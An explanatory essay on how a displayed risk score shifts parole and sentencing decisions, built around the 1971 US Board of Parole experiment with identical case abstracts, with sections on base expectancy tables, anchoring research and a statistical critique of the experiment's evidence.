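# How a displayed risk score changes human decisions about the same case

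## Predictive scores and the decisions they inform

In 1971, groups of American parole board members decided the same set of written cases. The statistical score they saw for a prisoner's chance of success on parole varied by group, and some groups saw no score. The average prison time that members imposed shifted with the score, but seeing a score did not bring them into closer agreement with each other.

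A displayed risk score is a statistical prediction about a case, shown to the person who decides it. Actuaries have used similar life tables since the seventeenth century. Researchers had been building tables for parole since the 1920s, but few boards had adopted them when Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues began a three-year project with the United States Board of Parole, whose members were shown such scores. They reported on the project in *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making* (1974). Judges, doctors and child protection workers now see comparable scores.

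### What a parole board decides

Parole is supervised, conditional release from prison before the end of a sentence. In the early 1970s the federal parole board had eight members, whom the President appointed for six-year terms. It had parole authority over federal prisoners serving sentences of 181 days or longer. An adult with an ordinary sentence became eligible after serving a third of the maximum term. A board member or hearing examiner interviewed him at the institution and took the case back to Washington, where members voted individually on the file. Two members had to agree to reach a decision.

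The parole board could parole a prisoner, continue him to a set date, or continue him to the end of his sentence less the days earned by good behaviour. A refusal was seldom final, because most prisoners had at least two hearings, and a man the board never paroled could still leave early on his good-time credits, usually under the same conditions as a parolee. For young offenders sentenced under the Youth Corrections Act, the law required parole no later than two years before the sentence ended. In many cases, then, the board was choosing when a prisoner would go home, so the researchers measured decisions in months. "Time held" means the further months in prison that a decision imposes, with immediate parole counted as zero.

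Federal parole board members had to follow the law when choosing a release date. It required a reasonable probability that the prisoner would live at liberty without breaking the law, that he had substantially observed the prison's rules, and that his release was compatible with the welfare of society. State boards weighed similar considerations. Dawson (1966), in *The Decision to Grant or Deny Parole*, drew on field observation in Kansas, Michigan and Wisconsin and concluded that the probability of reoffending was "by no means the sole concern" of a board. Boards sometimes released men they thought likely to reoffend, probably in some cases because mandatory release was close and they preferred a little supervision to none. They also held men they thought safe. Public reaction mattered too. In Wisconsin, the only parole recommendation that the responsible state official had vetoed in recent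 years concerned a heavily publicised offence and a prisoner who had served relatively little time.

Even where risk was the issue, Dawson found no fixed threshold. A board wanted much more proof before releasing a man if it feared an assault or a killing than if the worst it expected was that he would get drunk and forge a cheque. Two members could therefore agree on the probability of failure and still want different release dates, because they feared different offences or disagreed about how serious they were.

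A correct prediction can still leave the decision open. Gottfredson and colleagues describe S. B. Warner's 1923 study of the Massachusetts parole board, which counted a sexual offence against release even though sexual offenders succeeded on parole more often than most other groups. The board was wrong about the risk, but a member who held these men longer because he thought the offence deserved more punishment had no reason to change his mind on seeing the figures.

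Board members considered statistical predictions relatively unimportant. In a survey early in the federal project, representatives of the federal board and of state boards rated 101 items of information for their importance to a parole decision. The statistical prediction came 68th in the federal ranking and 70th in the state ranking. Yet they counted protecting the public, and releasing people when they were most likely to succeed, among their most important goals. They cared about what the score predicts but preferred to judge it for themselves. A decision-maker's own estimate of the chance of success or failure is called a clinical estimate.

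### Building a base expectancy score

The parole prediction in these studies is the base expectancy score, which comes from an experience table. To make one, researchers use the files of prisoners who have already left prison. They record the prisoners' characteristics, find out who successfully completed a set period on parole, and identify the characteristics associated with success. *Long-Term Predictive Utility of the Base Expectancy Score* (1993) describes a California scale built from the case files of 873 men released to parole supervision.

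The National Council on Crime and Delinquency, whose research centre ran the federal project, printed one of the California tables, form 61B, in a report on its work. The form has only seven items. Its makers used multiple regression, a statistical method that weights each item by what it adds once the others are known. Items that largely repeat others drop out. For example, men with many convictions also tend to have many arrests, so the number of arrests adds little once the number of convictions is known.

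Take a man who enters prison at 25 for car theft. He has never used opiates, nobody in his family has a criminal record, and he has no aliases. He has been in custody once before, and he has not gone five years without an arrest.

| Item on form 61B | Points | This man |
|---|---|---|
| Free of arrest for five years or more | 16 | 0 |
| No history of opiate use | 13 | 13 |
| No criminal record in the family | 8 | 8 |
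| Offence other than cheques or burglary | 13 | 13 |
| Age at commitment | 0.6 × age | 15 |
| Constant, added for everyone | 21 | 21 |
| Aliases | −3 each | 0 |
| Prior incarcerations | −5 each | −5 |
| **Total** | | **65** |

A total of 65 points falls in the band from 63 to 72, where 64% of past parolees had favourable outcomes after two years. The near match of 65 and 64 is a coincidence, since the total is a count of points and the percentage comes from the records. The rate of favourable outcomes was 87% in the top band (92 to 100 points) and 14% in the bottom band (0 to 14 points).

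Because scores are grouped into bands, the prediction changes in steps. A single alias would lower this man's score by three points to 62, putting him in the next band down, where 53% succeeded. Five years without an arrest would have raised his score to 81, in a band where 76% succeeded. Every score from 63 to 72 gives the same prediction. On Form 61B, "base expectancy score" means the total points, but the term is more useful when it means the percentage of similar past prisoners who succeeded, because that is what matters to a board.

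This percentage describes a group. The form stated that the prisoner "belongs to a group in which" a given percentage had favourable outcomes. Out of a hundred men like the car thief, about 64 succeeded, and nothing on the form distinguishes them from the 36 who did not. A table with other items would place him in a different group with a different percentage, which would also not be a fact about him alone. A board member who knows something that the form leaves out, such as a firm offer of work, may have good reason to expect a better or worse outcome.

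A higher base expectancy score means a lower risk. Modern risk assessment instruments score the chance of reoffending, missing court or another harm, so a higher score usually means a higher risk. On such a scale, the car thief's 64% chance of success would be a 36% chance of failure. A high score therefore favours release in the parole studies but usually counts against it in studies of modern courts.

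### Reliability and validity

A scoring tool is reliable if its measurements are stable, for instance if two clerks who score the same file arrive at the same total. It is valid if its scores correspond to what later happens. Gottfredson and Gottfredson point out in *Accuracy of Prediction Models* that poor reliability limits validity, since a prediction can be no better than the data behind it. This was a practical worry for the federal project because its case files were often incomplete and sometimes contradicted themselves.

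Researchers usually express validity as a correlation, a measure of how closely two things go together. It is 0 when there is no linear relation between them, 1 when they rise together in a perfectly linear way, and negative when one falls as the other rises. When the National Council on Crime and Delinquency tried form 61B on adult federal offenders, the correlation between score and parole outcome was .31. For example, if 200 men, half of whom succeed, are split into the 100 with the better scores and the 100 with the worse, a correlation of .31 between half and outcome means that about 65 men succeed in the better half and 35 in the worse. Predicting success for everyone in the better half and failure for everyone in the worse would therefore be wrong for about 35 men in each.

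A table always fits the people it was made from somewhat too well, because part of any pattern in one sample is peculiar to that sample. Only a test on new cases, such as the federal prisoners, shows how much of the pattern holds for other people. Form 61B worked about as well for federal adults as it had for Californians, but Gottfredson and colleagues found that it was not valid for young federal offenders.

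A percentage of correct predictions can also mislead. Gottfredson and Gottfredson give the example of a population in which 20% fail on parole. Predicting success for every prisoner would be right 80% of the time, more often than a device that is right 78% of the time. A yes-or-no forecast is also a poor use of the score for a board that chooses dates. On form 61B, every band from 44 points upwards had a success rate above one half, so such a forecast would predict success for all of those men and ignore the difference between a 53% and an 87% success rate.

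A correlation of .31 is modest, but human prediction may be worse. Gottfredson and Gottfredson review comparisons from psychiatry, graduate admissions and other fields, and conclude that in most of them statistical predictions outperform human ones. The federal board still distrusted form 61B because it had only seven items, and objected that all seven were fixed on the day a man entered prison, so nothing he did there could count. The board asked for a longer table, and the researchers tried one with 20 items in real cases from November 1971. By April 1974, according to Hoffman and Beck (1974), in *Parole Decision-Making*, the board was using an experience table called the "salient factor" score in its decisions.

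### What a displayed score can change

A score may change a person's estimate of the risk, the average decision, or how much people deciding the same case differ from one another (the within-group spread). One of these can change without the others, although much of the hope for experience tables rested on the assumption that they move together.

Suppose that five board members, working separately, decide to hold the same prisoner for 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 more months. The mean is 12 months, and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, is about 8.5 months. Now suppose that a less favourable score leads each member to add six months. The mean rises to 18 months, but the standard deviation stays the same. If the members had instead chosen 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 months, the mean would also be 18, but the standard deviation would be about 1.4. The mean alone does not distinguish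 these two outcomes, although in the first the prisoner's release date still depends heavily on which member decides his case.

Two parole board members who start with very different clinical estimates may both revise them to 64% and still disagree about the release date, because they differ over what the offence deserves or how early release would affect prison discipline. People may also reach the same decision by different routes. In exercises where participants called up items of information about a case as they wanted them, Gottfredson and colleagues found that they often reached the same decision from entirely different information. A study therefore has to measure estimates and decisions separately to show what effect a score had.

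Ordinary records cannot isolate the effect of a displayed score, because prisoners with low base expectancy scores have longer criminal histories than prisoners with high ones, and a board would hold many of these low scorers longer even without seeing a score. The identical-case design avoids this problem. The researcher makes copies of one case file that differ only in the displayed score and gives them to different people at random. Since the prisoner is the same on every copy, any difference between the groups' mean decisions, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the score. This difference is the average shift. The standard deviation within each group measures the spread, and another group that sees no score shows how much people disagree without one.

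The design has weaknesses. At most one of the scores can be the one the prisoner's record would produce, and a reader who knows such tables may notice that the others do not fit. The case is usually a vignette, a written summary used in place of a real file, and nobody goes to prison because of the answer. A vignette's lack of detail matters more in some settings than in others. Dawson found that the Kansas board decided real cases from little more than a short description of the offence, the sentence, a disciplinary record and a note of any other authority waiting to take the man into custody, whereas boards in Michigan and Wisconsin had full reports.

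An average shift towards a displayed risk score does not prove error. If the score is valid, a decision-maker who has underestimated someone's risk should move some way towards it. Anchoring means moving further towards the score than its information justifies. This is a stronger claim and needs separate evidence.

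## Why a displayed number might move a judgement

How far a displayed score should move someone depends on how accurate the score and the person's own estimate are. Suppose a parole board member reads a file and puts the prisoner's chance of success at 50%, then sees a base expectancy score of 70%. It could be sensible for him to stay at 50%, adopt 70%, or settle somewhere in between.

### How far a reasonable person would move

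Treat the board member's estimate as the prisoner's true chance plus some error, and treat the score in the same way. Assume that both are right on average and that their errors are unrelated. If u is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the member's errors and v that of the score's errors, the most accurate weighted average of the two gives the score a weight of

w* = u² / (u² + v²)

and leaves the remaining weight for the member's own estimate. With invented error sizes, the member who started at 50% and saw 70% should end up here:

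| Member's typical error (u) | Score's typical error (v) | Weight on the score (w*) | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 12 points | 0.2 | 54% |
| 12 points | 12 points | 0.5 | 60% |
| 24 points | 12 points | 0.8 | 66% |

Even a member who predicts better than the score should move a little towards it, because unrelated errors partly cancel. In the middle row, the combined estimate is typically off by about 8.5 points, compared with 12 for either source alone. If statistical predictions usually outperform human ones, as Gottfredson and Gottfredson concluded, the score should usually get more than half the weight.

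In practice the errors overlap, because a board member reads much of the same criminal record that went into the score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in the courts, distinguishes three influences on a judge's prediction: recorded information that the instrument also uses, such as age and criminal history; information the instrument lacks, such as an expression of remorse; and noise, for instance from fatigue. A member who relies only on the recorded information, and weighs it less consistently than the experience table does, has nothing to add to the score.

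If r is the correlation between the two errors, the best weight becomes

w* = (u² − ruv) / (u² + v² − 2ruv)

For the member in the bottom row, a correlation of .5 between his errors and the score's raises the weight he should give the score from 0.8 to 1, so he should adopt the score as his estimate. Relevant knowledge that the score leaves out, such as a firm offer of work, lowers that weight, because it makes his own estimate more accurate and its errors less like the score's.

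Nobody can observe one prisoner's true chance, so these error sizes have to come from many cases. Board members do not do this arithmetic in their heads. But if one group sees a score of 50%, another sees 70%, and everyone gives the score a weight of 0.5, the groups' mean estimates will differ by 10 points even though nobody has reasoned badly.

### Measuring the movement

Researchers use two ratios to describe how far people move. Weight of advice applies to one person, who gives an estimate, sees the score and then gives another estimate:

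weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed score − first estimate)

A member who goes from 50% to 60% after seeing a score of 70% has a weight of advice of 10/20, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the member ignores the score and 1 if they adopt it. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the score, and small changes can produce extreme values when the two are close. For example, a member who starts at 69%, sees 70% and finishes at 72% has a weight of advice of 3.

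The anchoring index compares two groups and needs no first estimate:

anchoring index = (mean answer after the high number − mean answer after the low number) / (high number − low number)

If people who saw a score of 70% give a mean estimate of 65%, and people who saw 50% give a mean of 55%, the index is 10/20, again 0.5. In a randomised experiment, both ratios estimate the weight people put on the score, provided everyone gives it the same weight and answers on the score's scale. Neither ratio measures whether that weight was right.

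When the answer is in months and the score is in percentage points, the same division gives a rate. For example, if two groups' scores differ by 20 points and their answers differ by two months, the rate is 0.1 months per point. This rate cannot be compared with an index of 0.5 from a study of probability estimates.

### Numbers that carry no information

A number that has nothing to do with the question should get no weight, so any average shift towards it is a mistake. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that received the number 10 and 45% in the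 group that received 65. The anchoring index, calculated from medians instead of means, is 20/55, or about 0.36. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The wheel matters because people who have just watched it spin have no reason to infer that the right answer is near its number. An ordinary question can give them a reason. If an experimenter asks whether a car is worth more or less than £5,000, a listener may reasonably infer that it is worth about £5,000.

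House prices are a less clear case. In 1987 Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and business students visit a house and read a booklet about it. The booklet's listing price differed between groups, and both agents and students gave higher valuations when it was higher. The anchoring index was 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. An index of 41% means that two listing prices $20,000 apart would produce average valuations $8,200 apart, which on a house of that period might be a difference of a tenth or less.

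A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an even larger index of 67% among estate agents. But a listing price can carry information, since a seller may know something about the house or the local market. These experiments therefore show that professionals respond to the number, but not how much of the response is error. Professionals also do not always respond strongly. In *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, Diaz (1997) gave some appraisers an earlier valuation by an anonymous expert. Their valuations differed from those of other appraisers in the direction that anchoring predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

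Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested the effect of random numbers on criminal sentencing in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one experiment, described in Englich's *Blind or Biased?* (2006), practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand chose longer sentences.

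In case participants had not believed the instructions, the researchers ran another experiment in which participants threw dice to set the demand and wrote the result on their own questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was again three or nine months. The participants were junior lawyers with some experience of criminal cases. Accounts of the study often call them judges, perhaps because they played that role and Englich herself refers to "the judges' sentencing decisions". 79% said that the demand was not relevant to their sentence, yet the average sentence was about five months after the low throw and about eight after the high one. The average sentences differed by about three months and the demands by six, so the anchoring index was roughly one half.

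The junior lawyers who did consider the demand relevant may account for part of that difference, but giving weight to a dice throw is an error whether or not the person admits it. Working judges made the same kind of error when the instructions said the number was random. According to Englich, experienced judges in this line of research differed from junior lawyers only in feeling more certain of their equally biased decisions.

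A base expectancy score, unlike a throw of dice, is related to parole outcomes, so moving towards it can be reasonable. Suppose an experiment with displayed scores finds an anchoring index of 0.5. That is the right response if the participants' own estimates are about as accurate as the score. If their typical error is half the score's, they should give the score a weight of only 0.2, and they have moved too far. If their typical error is twice the score's, they should give it a weight of 0.8, and they have not moved far enough. The same average shift could reflect overreliance, good judgement or stubbornness, so a shift towards a score that the researcher has described as accurate cannot by itself show a bias.

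### How a number could bias an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the number shown, decides it is too high or too low, moves towards a better answer and stops too early. For example, someone might find any figure from 25% to 45% plausible for the African share of United Nations members. She would stop at 25% if she started from 10% and moved up, but at 45% if she started from 65% and moved down.

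The starting point can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group whose sequence began with eight and 512 in the group whose sequence began with one. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little.

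Insufficient adjustment explains the effect of a displayed risk score less well. Englich points out that someone who finds a number plausible has no reason to adjust away from it, and a 64% chance of success on parole is plausible. A more recent preregistered study casts doubt on the mechanism in general. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested whether people move from an anchor in one direction towards their answer, and found no evidence that they do.

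Another explanation, selective accessibility, is that people who see a number first consider whether it might be correct, and in doing so call up facts that fit it. Even if they then reject the number, those facts remain fresh in their minds and weigh too heavily in their own estimates. A parole board member who sees a success rate of 35% might look through the prisoner's file for reasons to expect failure and dwell on an old escape attempt. If the same file showed a rate of 75%, she might dwell instead on the prisoner's trade certificate and his sister's offer of a room.

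*Playing dice with criminal sentences* includes a test of this explanation. Incriminating arguments came to participants' minds more readily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one. If a displayed score has the same effect, it may influence more than the estimate of risk. Someone who has been thinking about reasons to expect failure may also see the offence as more serious, and so impose a longer sentence than the change in their estimate of risk would justify.

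A number may also change a person's answer without changing what she believes. According to Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory, the number alters how people use the response scale. Someone who has just considered 90% may find 60% low, and so give that figure for a chance she would otherwise have called 50%. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, describes some evidence from civil cases that awards can change without a change in beliefs. In one study, mock jurors awarded more when plaintiffs demanded more, but did not judge the harm to be any worse. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the available evidence favours neither selective accessibility nor scale distortion, and suggest that each may explain only some aspects of anchoring.

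In experiments with risk scores, a score that changes how people use a percentage scale will shift their stated estimates but give them no new reason to change the prisoner's release date. If the score instead changes the evidence they think about, they may well change the release date too.

### How large the effect is

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Bystranowski and colleagues pooled the results of 29 studies of numerical legal decisions, such as damages and prison terms, with 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group that saw no anchor, and 0.91 in studies without one. We would expect part of this gap, because studies without a control group have to compare answers given after a high anchor with answers given after a low one. Those answers usually differ more from each other than either does from answers given with no anchor.

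These averages probably overstate the error in legal decisions. Bystranowski and colleagues found signs of publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results more readily than null ones. They also use "anchoring" for any pull towards a number, relevant or not, and many of the numbers in the studies they reviewed were plaintiffs' claims or prosecutors' demands. A large claim may reflect severe harm, so some movement towards it could be reasonable. They found preliminary evidence that the size of the shift depends on the number's relevance and the participants' legal expertise. Most of the literature they reviewed concerns civil rather than criminal cases.

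*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 effect sizes from across all fields, about half from comparisons of high with low anchors. The average effect is 0.825 standard deviations, and it remains large after correction for extensive publication bias. But about 94% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular setting.

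Some of those differences bear directly on risk scores. In *50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint of the same meta-analysis, the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when people saw it without having to compare it with anything, and when they knew the subject. The wheel and dice experiments therefore give the clearest proof of bias but probably don't show its typical size. In a new preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, also reported in the preprint, knowledge again reduced the effect but financial incentives did not. Tversky and Kahneman likewise found that offering payoffs did not reduce it.

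Anchors can affect people's judgements even on subjects they know or care about. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a textbook chapter, describes a survey that gave more than 2,000 people a high or low anchor between 1985 and 1987 and asked them how likely nuclear war was. The survey used this question because most people had already thought about it and cared about the answer. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, lists the likelihood of nuclear war among the judgements that anchors have shifted.

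In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies of how much people would pay for goods or accept in exchange for them. They found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than the early experiments had suggested.

A displayed risk score estimates the same quantity the decision-maker is trying to judge, and it usually has official backing. Both features should make people respond more strongly to it than to a random number.

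### Why the average can move while disagreement stays

The five board members in the earlier example each added six months, so their average moved but their disagreement did not. A simple model shows when to expect this. Let a board member's final estimate of the prisoner's chance of success be

e = (1 − w)p + ws

where p is the member's own estimate, s is the displayed score and w is the weight given to the score, whether from sound reasoning, anchoring or both. Then let time held be

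d = a − be

Here b is the number of months that the member takes off the decision for each percentage point of expected success. The member's severity, a, is the number of months he or she would impose on a prisoner with no chance of success. It reflects everything besides risk that matters to the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise separate risk from other considerations for judges, who may weigh deterrence or retribution alongside any prediction.

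Substituting the estimate into the decision gives

d = a − b(1 − w)p − bws

Everyone in a group sees the same score, so each extra point changes every member's decision by −bw months. The mean changes by that amount too, and the differences between members stay exactly as they were. Those differences come only from a and p. If severity and clinical estimates are independent, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

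Var(d) = Var(a) + b²(1 − w)² Var(p)

A displayed score does not change the first term, but it can shrink the second, because members who give the score more weight rely less on their own differing estimates.

This example uses invented numbers. Each percentage point of expected success takes 0.2 months off the time held (b = 0.2), and members give the score half the weight (w = 0.5). Severity has a mean of 24 months and a standard deviation of 5 months. The members' own estimates have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

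| | No score | Score of 50% | Score of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate of success | 60% | 55% | 65% |
| Standard deviation of estimates | 12 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| Mean time held | 12 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| Standard deviation of time held | 5.55 months | 5.14 months | 5.14 months |

Raising the score from 50% to 70% cuts the mean time held by two months. Showing either score halves the disagreement about risk but reduces the disagreement about time held by only about 7%. Without a score, the variance of time held is 30.76, of which 25 comes from differences in severity and 5.76 from differing risk estimates. Showing a score lowers the 5.76 to 1.44, which brings the total to 26.44. Even if every member fully adopted the score, the standard deviation would still be 5 months because members would disagree about how severe to be.

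A risk score can bring decisions much closer together when people share the same aims and differ mainly in their predictions. For example, if severity had a standard deviation of 1 month instead of 5, most of the disagreement would concern risk, and showing a score would reduce the standard deviation of time held from 2.60 to 1.56 months.

The sentencing research suggests that legal professionals can differ widely over one case. Englich reports that experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file, along with the relevant law, chose anything from acquittal to fifteen months in prison. Such differences remained in the experiment that gave practising judges and prosecutors random sentencing demands, where sentences ranged from acquittal to twelve months on probation. That range combines the groups given high and low demands, so it does not measure the spread within either group, but the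 longest sentence was well above either demand.

Severity and clinical estimates may not be independent. A member who takes a hard line on punishment may also expect more prisoners to fail. The variance then has another term:

Var(d) = Var(a) + b²(1 − w)² Var(p) − 2b(1 − w) Cov(a, p)

The covariance, Cov(a, p), is negative when severe members tend to be pessimistic, which makes the last term positive and increases the spread. With a correlation of −.5 between severity and estimated success, and the other invented numbers unchanged, the standard deviation of time held is 6.54 months without a score and 5.70 with one. The score now reduces disagreement by about 13%, because it moderates the pessimism that had added to the time severe members chose.

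If severe members instead tended to be more optimistic, with a correlation of +.5, a score would slightly increase the spread, from 4.33 to 4.52 months. Their optimism offsets their severity, and giving weight to the score removes part of that offset.

Disagreement can also grow if people give the score different weights. Suppose again that severity and estimates are independent, but that half the members ignore the score and the other half adopt it completely, so the average weight is still 0.5. If the score is 40%, half the members estimate 40% and the rest keep their own estimates, which average 60%. The standard deviation rises from 12 to about 13 points for the estimates and from 5.55 to 5.65 months for time held. The mean time held is still two months longer than with no score, as it would be if every member gave the score a weight of 0.5.

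The usual tests of anchoring would be a poor way to predict which members would follow the score and which would ignore it. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates that people had made after seeing an anchor, and found that these tests do not reliably measure how susceptible an individual is.

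## The 1971 experiment with parole board members

Illinois began using parole prediction in 1933, according to *Parole Prediction* (Lejins, 1962), but few other boards followed. Hayner wrote about their reluctance in 1958, and Evjen did so in 1962 in a special issue of *Crime and Delinquency* that Lejins introduced. By then, critics had long argued over how to weight the items in an experience table, and whether fixed facts about a prisoner mattered more than things that could change, such as his attitudes. Tables made from different groups of parolees also gave inconsistent predictions.

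Gottfredson and colleagues thought the main doubt about using statistics in parole decisions was ethical. Few people denied that statistics could estimate the chance of success on parole, but many questioned whether a board should use such an estimate to decide about an individual. Researchers had also given boards little help. Most had never tested their prediction tables on new cases, and from about 1930 researchers had turned from parole decisions to the causes of crime. They concentrated on whether a man would offend again and overlooked a board's other concerns.

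A board that distrusts scores might ignore them, and then a better table would not change its decisions. The project therefore tested whether displaying a score affected decisions.

### The exercise

In June 1971, representatives of 40 paroling agencies met the United States Board of Parole in Washington to hear about the project. They saw a demonstration of a computer terminal that retrieved case records, discussed what information a board needs, and decided some cases from short written abstracts. *Do Experience Tables Matter?* (Hoffman and Goldstein, 1973) reports on the case decisions. Hoffman was a research associate on the project.

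The researchers randomly allocated 43 participants to six groups of 8, 7, 8, 5, 7 and 8 people. The exercise took 40 minutes. One case abstract described Robert Johnston, a prisoner convicted of car theft. Participants who read it could parole him immediately or hold him for 1 to 36 more months. The other cases called for the same decision.

Each group read the same facts about a prisoner, but the base expectancy score, which indicated his chance of success, could differ from group to group, and for most cases some groups saw no score. Gottfredson and colleagues note that the participants did not know about these differences.

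The researchers told the board members to treat the scores as extremely reliable and valid. This removed one reason for ignoring the scores, but it also presented them as much better predictors than real tables such as form 61B, which had a modest correlation of .31. The exercise therefore tested how members use a score they have been told to trust.

Hoffman and Goldstein left a seventh case out of their analysis. The remaining six cases and six groups gave 36 combinations, or cells, each containing one group's decisions about one case. In 26 cells the group saw a score, and in 10 it did not. The sixth case was split into two, numbered 6a and 6b, which makes seven comparisons between groups that saw different scores. The totals imply this layout:

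| Case | Groups that saw a score | Groups that saw no score |
|---|---|---|
| Each of cases 1 to 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Case 6a | 3 | 0 |
| Case 6b | 3 | 0 |
| **All cells** | **26** | **10** |

The cells without a score show how much participants disagreed on their own. The cells with a score show whether mean time held fell as the score rose, and whether participants who saw the same score disagreed less than those who saw none.

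### What the participants decided

Without a score, participants' highest and lowest estimates of the same prisoner's chance of success differed by 41 percentage points on average. That is more than the 34-point difference on form 61B between the band with a 53% success rate and the top band, with 87%. In a group of seven whose estimates follow a normal curve, a range of 41 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points.

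A shared prediction could therefore have made members' decisions much more alike, and the federal board had reason to want that. During the three years of the project, newspapers and members of Congress accused the board of secrecy, arbitrariness and caprice. If a prisoner's release date depended on which board members read his file, a score that reduced their disagreements would have addressed part of the criticism.

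But the spread in time held within each group was not significantly smaller when participants saw a score. People who read the same abstract, saw the same score and had heard that it was extremely reliable still chose very different release dates.

In five of the seven comparisons, mean time held fell as the score rose, as expected, since a higher score meant a lower risk. In a progress report of January 1973 summarising the experiment, Gottfredson and colleagues wrote that the score "did not appear to reduce the variation" within groups, but that different scores for the same case did appear to shift the average time held.

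### How strong is the evidence for an average shift?

Five out of seven is weak evidence that the scores had an effect. If they had none, each comparison would be equally likely to go either way, and five or more would go in the expected direction about 23% of the time.

The two exceptions, however, are only weak evidence against an effect. In the invented example from the previous section, a 20-point difference in score changed the mean time held by two months, and the standard deviation within a group was 5.14 months. With seven people in each group, the group that saw the better score would still choose the longer average time in nearly a quarter of comparisons, because of chance differences in who was in each group. Under those assumptions, the probability of exactly five successes in seven would be about 30%, compared with 16% if scores had no effect, so the count favours an effect by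 less than two to one.

These figures are calculated as if the seven comparisons were independent. They were not, because the same 43 people decided all the cases. A group with several severe members would probably have been severe throughout, and if it also happened to see mostly low scores, its severity would look like an effect of the scores.

Small groups make this worse. One group had only five members, so a single member who chose 36 months instead of immediate parole would have raised its mean by 7.2 months.

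Hoffman and Goldstein also calculated a correlation between displayed score and mean time held for each comparison. A negative correlation means that groups shown better scores chose shorter times. For case 6b the correlation was −1.0, the strongest possible, but it rests on only three group means, which would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. Across seven comparisons, two with three groups and five with four, the chance of at least one perfect predicted order is about 44%, if we again treat the comparisons as independent.

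A correlation of −1.0 doesn't show that the effect was large, either. Suppose that three groups saw scores of 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation would be −1.0 if they held the prisoner for an average of 24, 12 and 0 months, but also if the averages were 12.2, 12.1 and 12.0 months, a difference of about six days between the first group and the last. Averaging also hides disagreement within each group, so a correlation based on group means can be much stronger than one based on individual decisions.

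The article's design table and footnote 8 are also inconsistent about which groups saw case 6a and which saw 6b. With only three points, such an error could greatly change the correlation. For instance, if groups with scores of 40%, 60% and 80% chose means of 18, 12 and 6 months, the correlation would be −1.0. Swapping the first two scores would change it to −0.5. Excluding both parts of case 6 leaves five comparisons, of which three or four went in the expected direction.

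The response scale may have hidden some of the effect. Participants could choose nothing shorter than immediate parole, so where most would have paroled a man anyway, a better score could do little to lower the average. The scale also stopped at 36 months, even for a participant who wanted to hold someone for four years.

The shift is still credible because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and gave them identical abstracts. It was also in the direction that ordinary reasoning and anchoring would both produce. Hoffman and Goldstein described the data as suggesting their conclusions rather than confirming them.

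We cannot tell from the experiment whether the participants changed their judgments too much, because they had heard that the scores were extremely valid and so had reason to give them a lot of weight.

### Could the experiment have detected closer agreement?

The result for within-group spread is easy to overinterpret. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and standard deviations from small groups are very imprecise. In a group of seven, chance typically moves the standard deviation by about 29% in either direction. If the true standard deviation were 5.5 months, a sample value from about 4 to 7 months would not be unusual.

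It helps to combine the cells by averaging the spread over the 10 without a score and over the 26 with one. A randomisation test can then check whether the difference between the two averages is larger than chance would produce. The test picks 10 of the 36 cells at random, from about 254 million possible choices, treats them as the ones without a score and recalculates the difference. It repeats this many times. If a large share of the random picks give a difference at least as big as the real one, the real difference is no evidence of an effect.

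Even after averaging, the difference in spread would have a standard error of about 11%, so a reduction of less than about 20% would usually not be statistically significant. The true margin of error was probably wider, because 43 people making repeated decisions provide less information than 36 separate groups would.

In the earlier example, showing a score reduced the spread in time held by 7%. If the standard deviation of members' own estimates is 15 points instead of 12, in line with the range of estimates at the conference, the expected reduction rises only modestly, to about 10% if members give the score half the weight and 14% if they adopt it completely. An experiment of this size would usually have failed to detect any of these reductions.

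The experiment would probably have detected a much larger effect, such as the 40% reduction in the earlier example, where members differed little in severity and disagreed mainly about the risk. The 1971 result is evidence against that description of a parole board, but it leaves open whether a score makes decisions slightly more consistent.

### An exercise with nothing at stake

The participants' written answers did not affect when any prisoner was released. Participants did not meet Robert Johnston and were not accountable to anyone for the result, whereas a federal board member needed a colleague to agree. If participants worked through all seven cases, they had less than six minutes for each.

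It is unclear whether members relied on the score more or less in this exercise than they would have in real cases. A short abstract contains few competing facts, so a number that the researchers have vouched for may influence members more than it would in a thick file. But a member who expects criticism if a parolee reoffends might rely on an official score more in a real case than in an exercise.

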